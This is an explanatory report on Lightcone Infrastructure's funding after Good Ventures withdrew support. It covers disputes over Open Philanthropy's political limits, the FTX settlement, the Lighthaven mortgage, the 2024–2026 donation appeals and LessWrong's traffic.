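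### How far the constraint reached

In November 2024 Austin, a commenter on Tremlett's post, wrote that Moskovitz and the two organisations seemed to dislike the rationalist "brand" because it attracted people associated with the political right. Austin also reposted a comment in which Habryka listed people and organisations that he believed could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy. Habryka said he was speculating about some of this but was confident of the broad trends.

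The list combines cases with different causes. Habryka attributed the absence of one research group, ARC, to conflicts of interest, and was quite uncertain about another, Redwood Research. CFAR was also on the list, but Open Philanthropy had given it its exit grant four years before the announcement.

Habryka's most disputed claim was that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center". Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered, "This is false." Robinson gave no evidence, and Habryka complained that this left nothing to discuss. Someone else offered a counterexample, a think tank that worked with conservative lawmakers in Norway, but Habryka replied that he had meant American politics.

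Habryka then gave an OpenAI model a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants, and it found no right-of-centre American policy groups among the recipients. Another commenter suggested running the same check for the left, and the model labelled 11 of the 151 grants left-of-centre. This is weak evidence, because the 11 included campaigns for more housing and grants for global health, which many conservatives also support.

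Habryka also clarified that he thought many of Open Philanthropy's staff would love to fund more groups on the right, and that the limits came from Moskovitz. That is easier to reconcile with Robinson's denial, at least if Robinson meant what the staff wanted. Habryka's account also has some support from Open Philanthropy's side. Aceso Under Glass links to a comment by Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy employee, and describes it as being about Good Ventures not funding right-of-centre work. Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, had complained that month about growing misconceptions among rationalists and effective altruists. He said that Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had limited money, staff and knowledge, and that like most funders they turned down the vast majority of opportunities they saw.

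Habryka gave his fullest account on the podcast in April 2025, where he offered an explanation for how a short list of exclusions could have such wide effects. He said that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. He said a project therefore had to be *obviously* safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because the staff might not get to explain why a risky-looking one was fine.

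Berger's statements support part of this. Before the announcement, he had written that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved, and that some decisions his staff would until recently have made alone would now reflect their input. He had also said that grants needing Good Ventures' attention would face a higher bar. But he did not say that reputation was the reason. Habryka was also hardly neutral, since he had told Moskovitz in 2024 that he thought the two organisations' grants, taken together, were quite bad for the world.

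The podcast's hosts called the episode "pretty one sided" and said that Habryka was unhappy about this too. They had invited Open Philanthropy to record its own episode. It declined but sent a written response, which the hosts read at the end.

### The partial reopening of 2025

Open Philanthropy was meanwhile becoming less dependent on Good Ventures. Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that it was "increasingly incorrect" to think of the organisation as a single funder making decisions from the top, because more of its money came from partners with their own causes and limits. He had said in 2024 that his staff could still support an excluded area if a new donor wanted to fund it. Some commenters had heard otherwise from former grantees, and one wondered whether there had been a serious miscommunication.

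On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would again consider some of the work it had ruled out. It was open to work on digital minds, and would consider, case by case, a wider range of proposals in right-of-centre AI policy and "a couple other smaller areas", such as research on humanity's long-term future. A "wider range" implies that Good Ventures had previously restricted right-of-centre work, but not necessarily banned all of it. Berger did not think the change was huge, because Open Philanthropy could increasingly direct other donors' money to projects that didn't suit Good Ventures.

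He did not mention rationality community building, but his list of smaller areas included only examples, so it did not strictly rule Lightcone out. In December 2025, after Open Philanthropy had become Coefficient Giving, Habryka still believed Good Ventures would not fund Lightcone.

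## Lightcone's finances and fundraising after the withdrawal

Lightcone's finances were already strained when Good Ventures withdrew. FTX's Future Fund had collapsed, and FTX's bankruptcy estate had sued Lightcone to get its money back. SFF was still recommending grants, but Tallinn was withholding half the money to recover the cost of the settlement. Lightcone also owed $1 million a year in interest on its Lighthaven campus. Since then it has survived on income from the campus and on donations, mostly from individuals.

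### What FTX cost and what Good Ventures cost

The Future Fund had encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively, though it never paid for Lighthaven directly. In Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 appeal, Habryka wrote that the settlement cost about half of what FTX had given and legal fees cost another 15%. He spent most of his energy in 2023 on the case.

The settlement came to $1.7 million. If that was half of what FTX had given, the total was about $3.4 million, and Lightcone kept roughly $1.2 million after paying its lawyers. Tallinn and SFF's parent organisation, SFC, provided the $1.7 million, mostly as an advance on later donations. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone until he has withheld $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommendations.

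SFF was an uncertain source of money even without this. Once or twice a year, it asks a changing group of people whom Tallinn respects to recommend grants. About half of them have historically had to recuse themselves from decisions on Lightcone because they are friends with its staff, which substantially reduces the amount Lightcone receives.

Habryka estimated, "speaking extremely roughly", that Lightcone had one sixth of its 2022 funding left. He counted the Future Fund, Open Philanthropy and SFF as a third of that funding each. Losing FTX and Good Ventures removed two thirds, and withholding half of SFF's grants removed another sixth.

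The withheld money pays for the FTX settlement, so on these figures FTX's collapse cost Lightcone half of its 2022 funding and Good Ventures' withdrawal cost it a third. The equal shares are a simplification. Open Philanthropy's grants from 2020 to 2023 came to more than twice what FTX seems to have given, but FTX's money all arrived within about a year.

The timing also points to FTX as the main cause of Lightcone's cuts. Lightcone's spending fell from about $8 million a year to about $3 million during 2023, before Good Ventures left. In Lightcone Infrastructure's 2023 appeal, Habryka described the previous year's $10.5 million of spending as "heavily supported by FTX" and said Lightcone had since made massive cuts. That total included $6.25 million for renovating Lighthaven, which he thought should be spread over five to seven years. On that basis, spending for the year was a little over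 $5 million, so much of the later fall came from the renovation ending.

Good Ventures' exit removed money that could have supported the smaller organisation. The last award averaged $1.48 million a year (Open Philanthropy, *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023*, 2023). A renewal at that rate would have covered more than three quarters of the $1.9 million ordinary shortfall Lightcone expected in 2025, but Open Philanthropy never decided whether to offer one.

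Individual donors had already kept Lightcone going through 2023. Buterin and McCaleb gave $1 million each, Scott Alexander gave $100,000, and Patrick LaVictoire gave $50,000.

### Lighthaven and its mortgage

Lightcone bought the hotel that became Lighthaven for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million renovating it. Habryka said in the comments on Lightcone Infrastructure's 2024 appeal that Tallinn had provided a $20 million mortgage. The mortgage covered the purchase and about $3.5 million of the renovation, and money from SFF and Open Philanthropy paid for most of the rest. Interest is $1 million a year, or 5% of the loan.

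Tallinn was therefore Lightcone's mortgage lender, SFF's main funder and a contributor to the FTX settlement. Losing Good Ventures' funding left Lightcone heavily dependent on him, and Habryka and Moskovitz had both wanted the field to avoid relying so much on one person. The relationship may also have made the debt easier to manage. When an interest payment fell due in November 2024, Lightcone negotiated a delay until March.

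In late 2024, Habryka estimated that Lighthaven had cost about $2.5 million more than keeping the old offices would have. He added up about $3 million in renovation costs that the mortgage had not covered and $1.5 million in operating losses, then subtracted the $2 million the offices would have cost over the same period. This estimate assumes that the property is worth the $20 million Lightcone owes on it, but Habryka conceded that most buyers would pay much less because they would want to turn it back into an ordinary hotel. He thought that the project made sense in hindsight even without FTX, but that nobody would have taken the risk of funding it.

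The campus earned more than he had expected, and it also cost more to run:

| | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | $1.8 million | $2.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Running costs | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Interest | $1.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Shortfall | $0.8 million | None | $0.4 million |

The 2025 running costs included about $300,000 of property tax. Lightcone has applied for an exemption, and a refund would bring the campus close to breaking even for that year.

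Some donors worried that if Lighthaven failed, LessWrong would fail too. One commenter on the 2024 appeal gave $500 and said this risk was one reason for not giving more. Habryka replied that the reverse was true, since Lighthaven nearly paid for itself and LessWrong did not. The commenter then doubled the donation.

A member of Habryka's team was more cautious. He calculated that just under half of the money raised for 2025 would go to Lighthaven, mainly because of the delayed interest payment. He also pointed out that the campus's large costs are hard to avoid, so one bad year could endanger everything else Lightcone does. That seems right, since Lightcone can postpone a new LessWrong feature much more easily than a mortgage payment.

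### The appeal of late 2024

Habryka explained the $3 million target with a budget for the coming year, which he posted in the comments:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Six core staff, including payroll costs | $1,400,000 |
| Lighthaven upkeep | $1,600,000 |
| Lighthaven mortgage interest | $1,000,000 |
| Software and accounting staff | $330,000 |
| LessWrong hosting and software subscriptions | $120,000 |
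| **Total costs** | **$4,450,000** |
| Expected Lighthaven income | −$2,550,000 |
| **Ordinary shortfall** | **$1,900,000** |
| Interest delayed from November 2024 | $1,000,000 |
| **Money needed** | **$2,900,000** |

The first million dollars would pay the delayed interest and keep Lightcone running until May 2025. The second would fund it until November, when the next interest payment was due, and the third would cover that payment and the rest of the year.

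One commenter suggested cutting salaries in half, which Lightcone had already done. Habryka was taking no salary and had given Lightcone about $300,000 of his own money at the end of 2023. He did not think the pay cuts could continue, because he expected to lose staff. The $1.4 million in the budget probably assumes a return to normal pay, which Lightcone sets at about 70% of what its staff could earn in industry.

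Advertising would not have closed the funding gap. Habryka estimated that LessWrong's 20 million page views a year would earn about $40,000 at $2 per thousand views, a small fraction of what the site cost to run.

A donor called Drethelin opened the appeal with $150,000, and Lightcone renamed part of Lighthaven's gardens in thanks. Other gifts reported in the comments ranged from about $10 to $25,000. Lightcone at first offered a bench with a plaque for $1,000, but so many donors wanted one that it ran short of benches and raised the price to $2,000.

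The appeal raised just over $2 million, about two thirds of its target. Lightcone planned to borrow against a building it owned next to Lighthaven if it could not raise the rest. It did not need the loan because SFF and the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund gave more money in mid-2025. Habryka did not expect the Infrastructure Fund to give again, since its leadership was changing and he thought the new leaders would be more worried about being associated with Lightcone.

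According to Lightcone Infrastructure's December 2025 appeal, Lightcone used $3.1 million of donations in 2025, almost exactly what it received. Of this, $400,000 covered Lighthaven's shortfall, $1 million paid the delayed interest, and $1.7 million funded LessWrong and the other projects. Donations over the full year thus reached the original target, although the earlier appeal had fallen short of it.

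### LessWrong's traffic in 2025

LessWrong grew during this lean year. Google Analytics recorded almost twice as many users as in 2024, and about 65% more visits and page views. Habryka thought that automated visits by AI agents had roughly doubled the apparent increase. Correcting for that would leave about 50% more users and a third more visits and page views.

Even this may be too high. In late 2024, Habryka put LessWrong's annual traffic at around 3 million users and 20 million page views. His figures for 2025 were 4.2 million users and 22 million page views, which is 40% more users but only 10% more page views. The earlier numbers were rounded, though, and may cover a different period.

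LessWrong's traffic depends heavily on public interest in AI, so its growth does not show that the site could do without Good Ventures' money. Many of the site's metrics peaked in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and a widely read article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, and then fell back. In 2025 chatbots were sending hundreds or thousands of people to LessWrong every day. Lightcone had also built the website for *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI. That website attracted about 5 million readers and probably brought some of them to LessWrong. With this much interest in AI, LessWrong might have grown even faster on a larger budget.

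LessWrong's own budget may not have shrunk much. In late 2024 it was still over $1 million a year, not far below its 2023 level. The largest cuts were to construction and the old offices. Habryka said that Lightcone did less work on grantmaking software in 2025 largely because money for it was tight.

As the number of visitors to LessWrong grew, submissions more than tripled, and many were AI-generated text that broke the site's rules. The team built new moderation tools that cut the time needed to process submissions by about 40%. It also spent about eight months of staff time rebuilding the site's underlying code, a decision that divided the staff.

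In November 2025 Lightcone hosted Inkhaven, a residency at Lighthaven where 41 writers each published a blog post every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month, and those posts averaged 50 points in reader votes, compared with 28 for the rest. Inkhaven cost Lightcone only about $50,000 overall, mostly in lost rent from the campus.

### The appeal of December 2025

By December 2025 Lightcone again had less than a month of funding in the bank. It needed about $2 million for 2026, now that it no longer had a delayed interest payment to make, and it hoped to raise $3 million.

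Habryka said Lightcone needed at least $1.4 million to survive. If it raised only that much, it would take out a mortgage on the neighbouring building, which would cost about $100,000 to $120,000 a year in interest and lost income. If it raised less and had no firm promises of more, he expected to close Lightcone and start selling Lighthaven. He promised to find a good home for LessWrong's content but did not expect to run the site on a much smaller budget. If he was right about what buyers would pay for the campus, a sale might not have repaid its mortgage.

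SFF agreed to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million in donations, up to $325,000. Lightcone had applied for a 25% match, but Tallinn was still withholding half. Habryka expected the FTX advance to be nearly paid off if the appeal met its target. The match could contribute at most $325,000 towards repaying it, so Tallinn had probably already recovered most of the $1.29 million.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*, Alexander asked his readers to contribute. On 7 June 2026, the donation page for Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 towards a goal of $2 million. That was $57,155 above the level at which Habryka expected to close.

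The true total was probably higher. The page is on the donation site Every.org, but Lightcone also invited people to send large cryptocurrency gifts directly, and donors in Britain, Germany and Switzerland had separate ways to give. It is unclear whether the page counts any of this money or SFF's match. A 12.5% match on the amount shown would add about $182,000 and bring the total to $1.64 million, still short of the goal. Lightcone's page on Manifund showed another $82,005 in June 2026, but that page dates from the 2024 appeal and may include older gifts.

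Lightcone's income from Lighthaven had also become less secure. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, had supplied about $1.2 million of it in 2025 but was moving its summer programme to its own space. MATS paid less per day than almost any other guest, so Habryka expected the campus to eventually earn more without it, but for 2026 he expected income to rise by only $100,000 to $200,000.

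### Lightcone in 2026

In early 2026, Moskovitz gave $10 million to MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute and another organisation at the centre of the rationality community. The gift followed a fundraiser that had fallen short of its $6 million target, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). A few months before the gift, Lightcone had helped MIRI promote its book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and had built the book's website.

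The gift shows that Moskovitz was willing to support at least one group with close ties to LessWrong, but not that he had changed his mind about Lightcone, which also runs the forum and the venue where the community meets. The June total rules out a gift of that size to Lightcone through its Every.org page.

In November 2026, Lightcone was still running LessWrong and Lighthaven, and had returned to the funding work it had neglected in 2025. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* describes a new platform where donors can read applications and expert evaluations before committing money. If two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. For example, if one is giving $2 million in total and the other $1 million, they would pay $200,000 and $100,000 towards a $300,000 project. The platform's first round of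 grants had been decided by November.

Lightcone justifies the platform partly by complaining that funders often police the reputations and associations of the people they support, much as Habryka had argued to Moskovitz. The platform has since attracted at least one outside sponsor, the nonprofit Ought, which sponsors a fund for work on reasoning and knowledge. Applicants can apply through Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*. In *Giving Tuesday*, published on 1 December 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) made Lightcone Commons a focus of his annual advice to donors. A year earlier, he had named Lightcone itself as his first choice for donations and disclosed that he sat on CFAR's board.

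Lightcone's earlier grantmaking work had, if anything, made its own finances worse. Habryka had not felt comfortable applying for money from programmes that Lightcone ran, so each donor who gave through them left Lightcone with one fewer to ask. The new platform charges donors 5% of the grants they make, with 2% going to evaluators and 3% to Lightcone Commons. The platform would have to distribute about $67 million a year to earn Lightcone Commons $2 million, roughly what Lightcone needed from donors in 2026. Lightcone's earlier grantmaking software had distributed a little over $100 million in five years.
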